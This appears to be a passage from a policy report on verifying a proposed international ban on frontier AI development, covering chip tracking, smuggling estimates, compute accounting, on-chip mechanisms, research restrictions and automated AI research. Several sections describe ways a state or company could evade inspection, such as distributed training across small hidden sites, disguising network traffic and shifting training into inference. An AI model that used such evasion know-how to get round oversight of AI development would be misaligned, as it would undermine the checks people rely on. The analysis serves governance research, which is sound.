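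China's share is the hardest to estimate. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, estimated about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by adding up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and rented Western computing. A colleague, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, instead estimated how much computing China's chatbots, surveillance, recommendation systems and training runs need, and arrived at 2.8 million. The two had not shared their numbers beforehand. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second estimate assumes that 20 percent of China's chips are in use at any given moment. The colleague considers 10 to 30 percent plausible, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million.

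### Looking for hidden clusters

Appendix D of MIRI's agreement sets out how governments would find the remaining chips, starting with the largest clusters. The table gives its timetable and the methods it rates most useful. The running times assume 8-bit arithmetic at half speed, so they are about half as long as those given earlier for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for finding it | Useful methods besides mandatory reporting |
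|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity use, sales records |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, electricity use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews, inspections |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Sales records, sting operations, payments to owners |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sting operations, payments to owners, black-market monitoring |

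Except at the very largest sites, inspectors would have about as long to find a cluster as the cluster would need to complete a forbidden run. Article V of the treaty sets a stricter and probably unrealistic deadline, giving states 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the 16-chip limit. The appendix allows two years for the smallest of these clusters.

Big data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An H100 draws 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment roughly double that, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. A site that size needs substations and heavy transmission lines, and it gives off heat that satellites can detect. Burying the lines wouldn't help much, because the digging would take a long time and satellites could see that too. A data centre would be harder to spot in a building that already used a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues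 suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to check that it hasn't been converted.

A thousand H100s need only 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary factory could use. For clusters this small, sales records are more useful than satellite images. Nvidia, its rivals and the companies that build servers know who bought their products, and inspectors could compare those sales with the clusters that owners declare. They could also interview people who build data centres, including the technicians who install the cooling.

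Governments would offer to buy the chips in the smallest clusters. Owners who wanted to keep their chips could move them to a monitored building and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do. Governments would also buy broken chips so that nobody could repair them in secret, and police would pose as buyers and sellers to catch smugglers. Manufacturers could bundle location tracking with security updates, but owners trying to avoid detection would not install the updates.

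All of this is much harder if the government itself is hiding the chips. Foreign inspectors can't raid its warehouses or run sting operations on its territory. They would have to rely on satellites, electricity data, spies, spot checks of sales records, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. Even a secret data centre needs workers, such as electricians, who could report it, but few would do so in a country that imprisons people for talking to foreigners. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than trying to find a secret data centre later.

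### How many chips get away

American export controls on China are the nearest thing to a real test of chip tracking. They show what happens when a powerful country tries to control where chips go without the destination country's cooperation. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and a third of China's.

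Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. It first looked at chips leaving legitimate channels. Allegations in indictments and the press add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, seemed to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Epoch AI then adjusted the total for false or exaggerated allegations and for unnoticed smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. This gave an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

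The other method estimates sales within China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise openly. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, and got a total of about 700,000 chips. The final estimate combines the results of both methods, giving more weight to the one based on allegations.

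The close match is somewhat reassuring, but both methods depend on guesses about what smugglers try to hide. If 80 percent of smuggling came to light instead of 10 percent, the same list of cases would imply an eighth as many smuggled chips. Epoch AI took the middle value partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble chip smuggling. Some chips probably appear on both sides of the calculation.

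Other evidence also suggests that the total is large. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS calls such data patchy and likely unreliable. In customs records for 2024 and 2025, China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

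This record is discouraging, but it isn't a fair test of how a treaty would work, because Chinese police have had no reason to look for these chips. Beijing could question the dealers and follow the deliveries if it wanted to comply with a ban. But if it wanted to cheat, it would start with several hundred thousand chips whose paper trail ends at a shell company in another country.

### The export rule of November 2026

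Chinese companies that can't buy advanced American chips have often been able to rent them legally in third countries. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule to restrict this, and it took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other restricted countries.

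The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count together, so a customer can't avoid the limit by renting 400 chips in each of two connected buildings. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to restricted customers. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Recommendation systems like those online shops use are exempt.

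Private companies do much of the work, since they have to find out who owns their customers. If a data centre refuses to say, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences because of smuggling risks, although companies with American headquarters only have to send monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. About 40 countries were already subject to licensing, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and officials will decide applications under the data-centre rule case by case.

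These customer checks could be the start of an international register of who uses AI chips. But the rule restricts customers by nationality, regardless of what they compute. A Chinese company using 750 H100s and 8-bit arithmetic could reach MIRI's Strict Threshold in just over two weeks without anyone needing a licence. An American company could rent a hundred times as many chips for the same purpose. In November, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, which is closer to what a treaty would need.

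### Declared workloads and recomputation

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether it is training a new model or running an existing one. Its owner will not want to show them the model's weights, customers' questions or, in a military facility, anything. Scher and Thiergart describe one way round this, which they call compute accounting.

The operator records the chips, running time, program and data used for each job. When a job ends, the operator gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the records, a short code that reveals nothing about them but no longer matches if anyone changes them. Inspectors later choose some jobs at random, and a data centre that both sides trust runs them again. If the results match, the records are probably accurate.

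The operator can leave some chip time unexplained, as long as it is too little for a forbidden run. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 280,000 of them using 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed. So the operator can leave at most 3.9 percent of the month's chip-hours unexplained. But an operator could spread the same run over a year, which lowers the limit to about 0.3 percent.

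The same numbers determine how many jobs inspectors have to check. If a share *f* of the register is false, and a rerun always exposes a false entry, then the chance of catching at least one in *n* random checks is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 3.9 percent of the entries in the register are false, 76 random checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If only 0.3 percent are false, the same chance requires about a thousand checks. That many checks would be manageable if the jobs are short, but would take a lot of computing time if each job occupied a thousand chips for a week.

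An operator might cheat by declaring a real job, exaggerating how long it took, and training something else in the time left over. Inspectors would therefore have to compare running times as well as results. Even a perfect register would contain no information about chips that were never on it. The shared data centre is the bigger obstacle, because running a job again means taking a company's weights and data to a building where a rival government has influence. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and list it among the things that governments would have to start developing early.

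### Watching and limiting the network

Training also leaves traces in the traffic between chips. During training, each chip uses its share of the data to calculate how the model's weights should change, and the chips have to combine these changes, called gradients, thousands of times. A model with 100 billion weights produces about 200 gigabytes of gradients each time, at two bytes per weight. When the same model answers questions, the text it receives and produces takes up a few kilobytes per page.

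An inspector could measure this traffic with a device called a network tap. Regular bursts of hundreds of gigabytes would suggest training even if the contents were encrypted, but the operator could disguise the bursts by compressing them, spreading them out or mixing them with other data. A tap that recorded the traffic as well as measuring it could help to confirm that declared jobs really ran, but it would also hold the owner's secrets. MIRI's draft lists measurements of network traffic, power and heat among the methods that inspectors could use. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could identify training from electricity use alone when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise it. Identifying training would be easier if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then learn what undisguised workloads look like.

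A more forceful option is to make the connections too slow for training. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside. At 10 megabits per second, the outside connection can carry about 200,000 words a second, but sending 200 gigabytes of gradients would take 44 hours. The chips could serve customers but could hardly contribute to a larger training run. The limit would affect services that send out video more than chatbots.

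This is one of the most practical ideas in the field, because it needs only small changes to existing technology and inspectors never have to see any code. They do need regular access to the building, because the easiest way to defeat the limit is to plug in an extra cable. With 8-bit arithmetic, a group of 128 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months without any outside connection, so a treaty with MIRI's threshold would need smaller groups or additional checks. Groups of sixteen would be slow enough, but their 1,280 gigabytes of memory would barely hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. Groups much smaller than that would also prevent the permitted use.

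### Training spread over many sites

Slow connections are less of an obstacle if developers learn to train with less communication. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while. The sites then exchange and average the changes to their copies, and continue training. Sending 200 gigabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 27 minutes. Doing this twice a day would take up less than 4 percent of a project's time, although long gaps between exchanges can make training less effective.

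Companies now have good reason to put their chips in a few huge buildings, but a ban would give anyone trying to cheat good reason to scatter them. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centres. It may therefore not be safe to exempt sites that are too small to train a dangerous model by themselves.

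A low enough limit on outside connections would still slow distributed training at every monitored site, but not at hidden ones. Distributed training therefore makes finding chips more important, while making satellites less useful for finding them. MIRI's draft would also restrict research on training methods that let developers avoid monitored facilities.

### Mechanisms on the chip

Inspectors would need less access to buildings if chips could report where they are and what they are doing. The simplest version checks only location. A server sends a chip a coded message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away. Making it seem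 closer would require extracting the key and replying from another machine, so the main problem is protecting the key.

A more ambitious design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory for comparison with the declared job, or control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. An enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In principle, the device could confirm that a job was permitted without showing anyone the data.

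In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues were more cautious, citing an estimate of two to five years for mechanisms that could withstand a capable state that fears being caught. They knew of no significant progress since that estimate was published. Getting such mechanisms into new chips might take four years, but they hoped that adding them to existing chips would take one or two if inspectors already knew where the chips were. Less secure versions could be ready within months and might be enough against a company, but not against an intelligence service.

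Some designs would also let an outside authority switch chips off. That would make enforcement easier, but a government might reasonably hesitate to run its hospitals or army on hardware that a foreign council, or a hacker impersonating one, could disable.

### Permanent inspectors

The simplest method, which governments could use immediately, is to station inspectors in data centres to count the chips, install cameras and make sure that nobody takes anything out. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, and the American nuclear regulator stations two inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

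Inspectors can notice a missing rack or an unexpected cable, but they can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. A determined operator might replace real chips with dummies, bribe someone, or keep a second facility that the inspectors never visit. Inspectors are still essential because their presence makes other methods, such as network taps and equipment seals, harder to tamper with. Scher and Thiergart think that most of the technology isn't ready, but that physical access can often substitute for it.

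Access is also what governments are least likely to grant. Intelligence agencies own large numbers of chips and won't want foreign inspectors near them. MIRI's draft therefore allows more automated checks and fewer visits at sensitive sites. This makes the treaty easier to sign, but it gives a state that wants to cheat a reason to label its best data centre as military.

If no available method gives enough assurance, the draft requires the operator to switch the chips off and inspectors to check that they stay off. Inspectors can do this with today's technology because an idle chip uses little power and sends no data. But switching chips off is expensive for everyone who was using them for something harmless.

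### When training looks like inference

Reinforcement learning makes all of these checks less reliable because much of its computing can be inference. A model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. A model learning to program, for example, might write a thousand versions of a function, of which twelve pass the tests. Writing them is inference, and only the later adjustment of the weights, which can take a small part of the total computing, is training in the older sense.

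Suppose a developer uses 10,000 chips this way, with 9,000 producing attempts and 1,000 adjusting the weights. The 9,000 send out text, as a chatbot does, and occasionally receive a new copy of the weights. They don't need to exchange gradients, so they could sit in different buildings or countries, and a network tap at any one site would show traffic very like that of a commercial AI service.

New weights are the best clue that a data centre is training a model. If it only runs an approved model, the weights should be the same every day, so inspectors could compare fingerprints of them. Scher and Thiergart describe how to do this without exposing the weights, using a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved. Nvidia's chips already have a form of this, but it may not be secure enough against a state. A developer could also evade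 the comparison by having an approved model produce millions of good solutions at a monitored site, which takes only inference, and using them to train a different model somewhere else.

Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to count compute against the ban's limit. If a run uses 9 × 10^23 FLOP to produce attempts and 10^23 to adjust the weights, it reaches MIRI's Strict Threshold if both count, but only a tenth of it if the attempts don't. Leaving attempts out would give developers a reason to shift as much work as possible into producing them. A treaty that included them would need a rule for when an ordinary answer to a customer becomes part of a training run, since a company can save today's answers and train on them next year.

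Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one isn't doing dangerous research. In August 2025 they didn't consider the second problem urgent, because the models of the time did not obviously seem able to do much by themselves to advance the creation of superintelligence. If models became better at AI research before a ban began, inspectors would have to know more about what the models were working on, and more chips would have to stay switched off if inspectors couldn't find out.

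## Restricting research and existing models

Even perfect control over AI chips would not stop AI from improving, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models each year within the same limit on computing power. MIRI's draft treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that if a treaty controlled only one of the two, AI would keep advancing through the other.

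### How fast a compute limit loosens

Estimates of how much algorithmic efficiency improves each year range from about 3 times to about 60 times, partly because they measure different things. The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and others studied the pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites both this figure and a guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

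Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 standard tests into one capability number, *C*, for each model. They then assumed that

*C* = *k* × ln(*F*) + *b*,

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how strongly capability rises with compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who waits a year can therefore reach the same capability with less compute by a factor of

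e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The weak point is *k*. The Llama 2 models alone would give a yearly gain of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models 20, and the full range of uncertainty is from 1 (no gain) to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. Aaron Scher, who did the analysis, measured how quickly the least compute needed to reach a given test score fell among models from 2023 to 2025. The median across score levels was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by his judgement was about 60-fold. He expected 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

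If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a training run of 10^24 FLOP will match today's run of 10^26 FLOP after ln(100) / ln(*g*) years. The table also shows how many chips would be needed a year from now to match what 16 H100s, MIRI's limit for unmonitored clusters, can do today.

| Yearly gain | What it measures | Years until 10^24 FLOP matches 10^26 | Chips equal to today's 16 after one year |
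|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 6× | Combined test scores against training compute | 2.6 | 3 |
| 16× | Least compute to reach a given score, 2023–2025 (median) | 1.7 | 1 |
| 60× | The same (weighted average) | 1.1 | A quarter of one |

The same waiting times apply to smaller runs. A run just under 10^22 FLOP would need nobody's permission, and 16 H100s could finish it in two weeks. A run of that size would match one at today's Strict Threshold in 4.2 years at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress and 1.7 years at the median of MIRI's analysis. Regulators could keep lowering the limits, but they would soon have to inspect gaming computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines, and think it would be wrong to try.

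These waiting times assume that progress continues at the same rate, that test scores reflect real ability, and that only the final training run counts. The last assumption matters most for the high figures. Developers often train a small model on the output of a large one, a technique called distillation. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities for 3 percent of its training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy existing abilities, but it can't supply abilities that no model has yet. The figures of 16 and 60 therefore better indicate how soon a small project could reproduce today's best models than how soon it could surpass them.

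These estimates are also shaky. In the results table of the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, they range from 2 to almost 30,000 times a year, depending on the score level. A commenter took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable and blamed two inefficient models, but when Scher removed them, the median stayed at 16 and the average fell only to 44. The commenter accepted this and agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up progress, but still thought the method overstated progress because newer models are more closely tuned to the tests and do more of their work after training.

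Another assumption is that methods developed for huge training runs help small ones just as much. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Together, these improvements made training less than 10 times as efficient, whereas the 2024 estimate implies a factor of 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues think most of the difference comes from improvements that help more at larger scale. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was about 8 times as efficient as an older design at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. They extrapolate that, at the scale of training in 2023, the largest part of this change in design improved efficiency by a factor of about 350.

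If they are right, a hidden cluster gains less from new methods than a giant data centre does, and a cap on training would itself slow the discovery of better methods. But Epoch AI notes that their largest runs used about 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's Strict Threshold. Extrapolating from there to the 2023 scale of about 10^22 FLOP, as they do, is a very long stretch. Their result is also less reassuring about legal runs than about small hidden ones, because a run just under the threshold of 10^24 FLOP would be big enough to benefit from the gains they describe.

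Epoch AI's best guess is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50 times, though its author says the number could easily change. At the tenfold rate, the hundredfold gap would close in two years. Much of the gain may come from better training data, which a ban only on new algorithms would not restrict.

Progress also comes in jumps that averages hide. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the slow rate. An approach to AI very different from today's might need so little compute that limits on chips would not constrain it.

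### What a research ban would forbid

MIRI's draft would restrict four kinds of research:

- methods of training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capability or dramatically cut the compute it needs
- methods of training across scattered sites or otherwise getting round the thresholds
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips, which would also be easier to hide because they use less electricity

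An international office would sort this work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited research, which nobody could fund, host, teach or publish. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate models, would remain unrestricted.

The boundary between permitted and banned research is vague, and probably has to be. Suppose an engineer at a hospital finds a way to train a scan-reading program with a tenth of the usual data. The draft treaty explicitly permits research on medical diagnosis. But if her method works just as well on chatbots, it is the sort of discovery the treaty is meant to prevent, and she may not know this until after she has made it. The draft requires states to set up secure channels for reporting such accidental discoveries, but it doesn't settle how large an improvement has to be to count as "significant".

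*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would restrict much more research. It covers any improvement in the efficiency with which people develop, deploy or use frontier models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. A company that found a way to run its customer-service chatbot on half the chips might need permission. This version is harder to evade, but it covers a large part of computer science. In an emergency, the head of the treaty agency could also change what is restricted immediately, for up to thirty days, before the agency's council had to approve the change. A power like this is hard to avoid if a single paper can undermine the thresholds, but it means that a student's project could be legal when it starts and banned a week later.

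### How inspectors would check

Research leaves much less to inspect than a large training run does. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Eight is half the number that MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

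Inspectors would have some advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a researcher who wants to advance the frontier eventually needs more chips. Few people have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Most researchers also obey the law. Scher guesses that making such work a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If progress slowed in the same proportion, the waiting times in the table would become at least ten times longer. The slowdown probably wouldn't be exactly proportional, since the people who carried on might be the most determined.

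Scher's paper lists 28 ways to check compliance. For detecting secret projects, he has the most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Treaty members could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. Such a program is cheap and hardly intrusive, but it depends on an insider being willing to talk.

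International search warrants would be more intrusive. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors demand access to any site at short notice, and the host country may not refuse, but no member has ever used this power. Scher also includes lie detectors, but acknowledges that scientists have not established that they work for screening. Police could also pose as recruiters for a secret project and see who applied.

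Companies known to have the relevant skills would be supervised much more closely. Inspectors might station auditors in their offices, install monitoring software on work computers, and read research plans before work began and papers before publication. The strictest version would have researchers work in secure rooms without their phones. An AI could screen all of a company's code and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would then have to make sure the company had shown the AI all its code and hadn't found a way to fool it. The least demanding measure would have five or more employees from different departments sign a statement that no banned research was going on. Scher thinks this would be useless against a skilled cheat.

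The cleverest way to enforce a ban on research relies on the cheat's need for chips. Anyone training a model in a monitored data centre would have to submit the code, and inspectors would look for methods that were not publicly known before the ban. Someone might still make a discovery in secret, but using it on a large monitored cluster would reveal it to the inspectors. The check would not catch a project that also had a large hidden cluster.

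Scher calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge, and says that many of the checks on chip use still need a lot of development. He also warns that governments could use the same tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. His ranking of the methods is an informal judgement, because nobody has tried most of them for this purpose. The paper deliberately leaves open which research to ban, even though the methods' effectiveness depends heavily on that choice. He is uncertain how easy verification would be, which seems right.

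### Earlier restraints on research

During the Second World War, American and British physicists stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from Western journals and concluded that somebody was building a bomb. Spies supplied much of the other information the Soviet Union needed, and it tested its own bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. At most, secrecy delayed the Soviet bomb, even though a bomb also needs uranium or plutonium, which is far harder to get than a few computer chips.

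After the war the United States made the secrecy permanent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen with no access to government files, unless officials release it. Scher and colleagues use this as a model for AI research. Nuclear weapons still spread to more countries, though slowly, and it is hard to separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of controls on nuclear material.

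In 1974 a group of leading scientists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. The following year a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with voluntary guidelines, which still ruled out especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The pause gave scientists time to agree on precautions, and it shows that researchers will sometimes stop without being forced. But they stopped for only months, expected to start again, and most did not have large sums of money at stake. A ban on AI research would require much greater restraint from researchers who are paid far more.

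Encryption is a less encouraging precedent, and perhaps a closer one, because, like AI, it consists of mathematics and software. The United States used its arms export rules to limit the development and spread of encryption until 1996, but every smartphone now has strong encryption.

Paying researchers to do other work can help where a ban on research fails. In 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed, governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep its nuclear researchers in peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills to other countries. Scher and colleagues suggest similar incentives for AI researchers who lose their jobs because of a treaty. Competing with AI companies' salaries would be expensive, but the companies would have less reason to pay so much if they could no longer legally do the work.

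### Free speech and academic freedom

Forbidding people to publish an idea or teach it to students is different from forbidding them to run a machine, and in the United States it might be unconstitutional. In 1979 the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case as moot. The Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether secrecy by default violates the right to free speech. A ban on AI research would be harder to defend in one respect, because a better way to train a model is general mathematics that might have only harmless uses, such as making a translation program cheaper.

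Academic freedom also has a practical purpose. If officials decide what researchers may study and publish, outsiders can't easily check whether the ban is still necessary or whether the officials are protecting a favoured company. Such restrictions might also hinder research on controlling AI, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product.

Scher and colleagues reply that the restrictions would be narrow and would not affect most of science. They also argue that continuing without them is the greater threat to freedom, because whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, would have power that nobody could check. This is a good answer for people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who don't would be accepting real surveillance to prevent a tyranny they don't expect.

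A compromise would allow lectures and papers, and forbid only the experiments, the funding and the use of new methods in monitored data centres. This would be much easier to defend in court, but people working on a secret project could read the papers too.

### Models that already exist

A treaty can stop people from training new models but can't recall the ones they have already published. Anyone can copy released weights, and no one knows where all the copies are. Companies keep their most valuable models private, but Scher doubts that corporate security would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. When a treaty took effect, its enforcers would therefore not know how many capable models were already in circulation or who had them.

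Owners of existing models could also improve them. The treaty draft on the book's website counts any further training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training, and limits it to 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s running at half speed would perform that many operations in about five months, so an owner could exceed the limit at home within half a year.

Much smaller amounts of training may be enough. Epoch AI cites an estimate that individual improvements made after pre-training have usually raised performance as much as multiplying the original compute by 5 to 30. The move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to roughly a factor of 10 on some tests. If someone found another improvement of that size and applied it to gpt-oss-120B, the model would perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, fifty times MIRI's Strict Threshold,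 without anyone carrying out a forbidden run.

A developer can improve a model without changing its weights by writing better instructions, giving it tools, or letting it check its own work in a loop. The book's draft excludes such methods from its definition of how developers create frontier models, giving prompting as an example. MIRI's later text is stricter, and its commentary says that a ban would have to cover advances in running models as well as in training them. Neither version could do much about a person trying new instructions on a downloaded model.

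These improvements usually make a model more expensive to run, so chips again offer the best means of control. Scher suggests monitored chips could block any model not on an approved list. He compares this with the copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record. The block would also have no effect on chips that inspectors hadn't found.

### AI that does AI research

Interviews, auditors and whistleblowers are useful only as long as AI research needs people. Once a model can do the work, a secret project needs only the model's weights and enough chips to run it. The project can run as many copies as the chips allow, without human researchers who might defect or seek asylum. For this reason, the British draft bill would make automated AI research a crime in itself.

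In 2025 Scher and colleagues noted that some big technology companies already claimed that AI wrote a substantial share of their code. By mid-2026, according to Scher, the leading companies were working to automate their engineers' and researchers' work, though people remained important. He expects AI's share of this work to grow substantially within several years, and thinks that by the time a treaty takes effect AI systems will probably do much, perhaps all, of the research. The share of code written by AI is easy to count but is a poor measure of its contribution to discovery, because a model that writes most of a program may still depend on a person to decide which experiment is worth running. The companies are also assessing their own progress when they make these claims.

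The main fear is a feedback loop in which AI improves algorithms, the better algorithms produce AI that is better at research, and so on. Economists' models of this loop depend on a number, *r*, for the returns to research. Doubling cumulative research effort multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^*r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because efficiency then more than doubles each time effort doubles. It rises by a factor of 2.3 if *r* is 1.2, but by only 1.6 if *r* is 0.7, in which case the loop dies out. Epoch AI reports that existing estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1.

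Those estimates mostly assumed that efficiency grows 3 times a year. Epoch AI's guess of 10 times a year would raise *r* several-fold and make the loop look much more likely. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues make it look less likely. If much of the measured progress came from running a few good ideas at ever larger scale, a million automated researchers with a fixed number of chips might achieve rather little. Epoch AI's author now thinks the loop is less likely than he did before, but he hasn't ruled it out. He notes that better training data might get round the bottleneck, and nobody has run the relevant experiments at a large scale. Scher also writes that nobody has publicly established how far a shortage of computing power holds back frontier research.

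Whether computing is the bottleneck in AI research is one of the most important open questions for a ban. If it is, chip limits would restrain automated researchers as well as human ones. If it isn't, a project with a few hundred hidden chips and a stolen model could be dangerous, and inspectors would have to check what models were working on everywhere else. Scher proposes automatic filters that would look for forbidden research in everything a monitored model reads and writes. Searching a model's work raises fewer objections than searching a scientist's, and AI companies already use similar filters against other misuse. But users can sometimes disguise their requests, and proving to a foreign government that the filters cover every chip would be much harder than installing them.

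A treaty could also keep new models from becoming good at research. Scher's example is a rule that limits computer code to 5 percent of the training data and sets a maximum score on tests of AI research. He acknowledges that testers can't currently establish the upper limit of what a model can do. The rule would also come too late for any model that is already good enough at research.

### Would MIRI's design still be enough?

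In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence "if implemented today". They did not demonstrate this, and they added that advances in AI could weaken the agreement.

The compute threshold MIRI proposed is already less strict than it was. With training efficiency improving sixfold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP can now achieve what took 6 × 10^24 FLOP when the threshold was proposed. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B each took less than 6 × 10^24 FLOP, so a developer could now legally train models that match them. To restore the original strictness, officials would have to lower the threshold to about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could reach that in eight months instead of four years, so the limit on chips would have to fall as well. The draft lets officials make both changes.

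Automated research is a more serious problem for the claim, because the design was based on the assumption that the models of 2025 could do little of it. Scher and colleagues wrote that once AI could substantially automate its own development, a treaty would have to control how models are run as well as how they are trained. Less than a year later, Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of the research by the time any treaty began.

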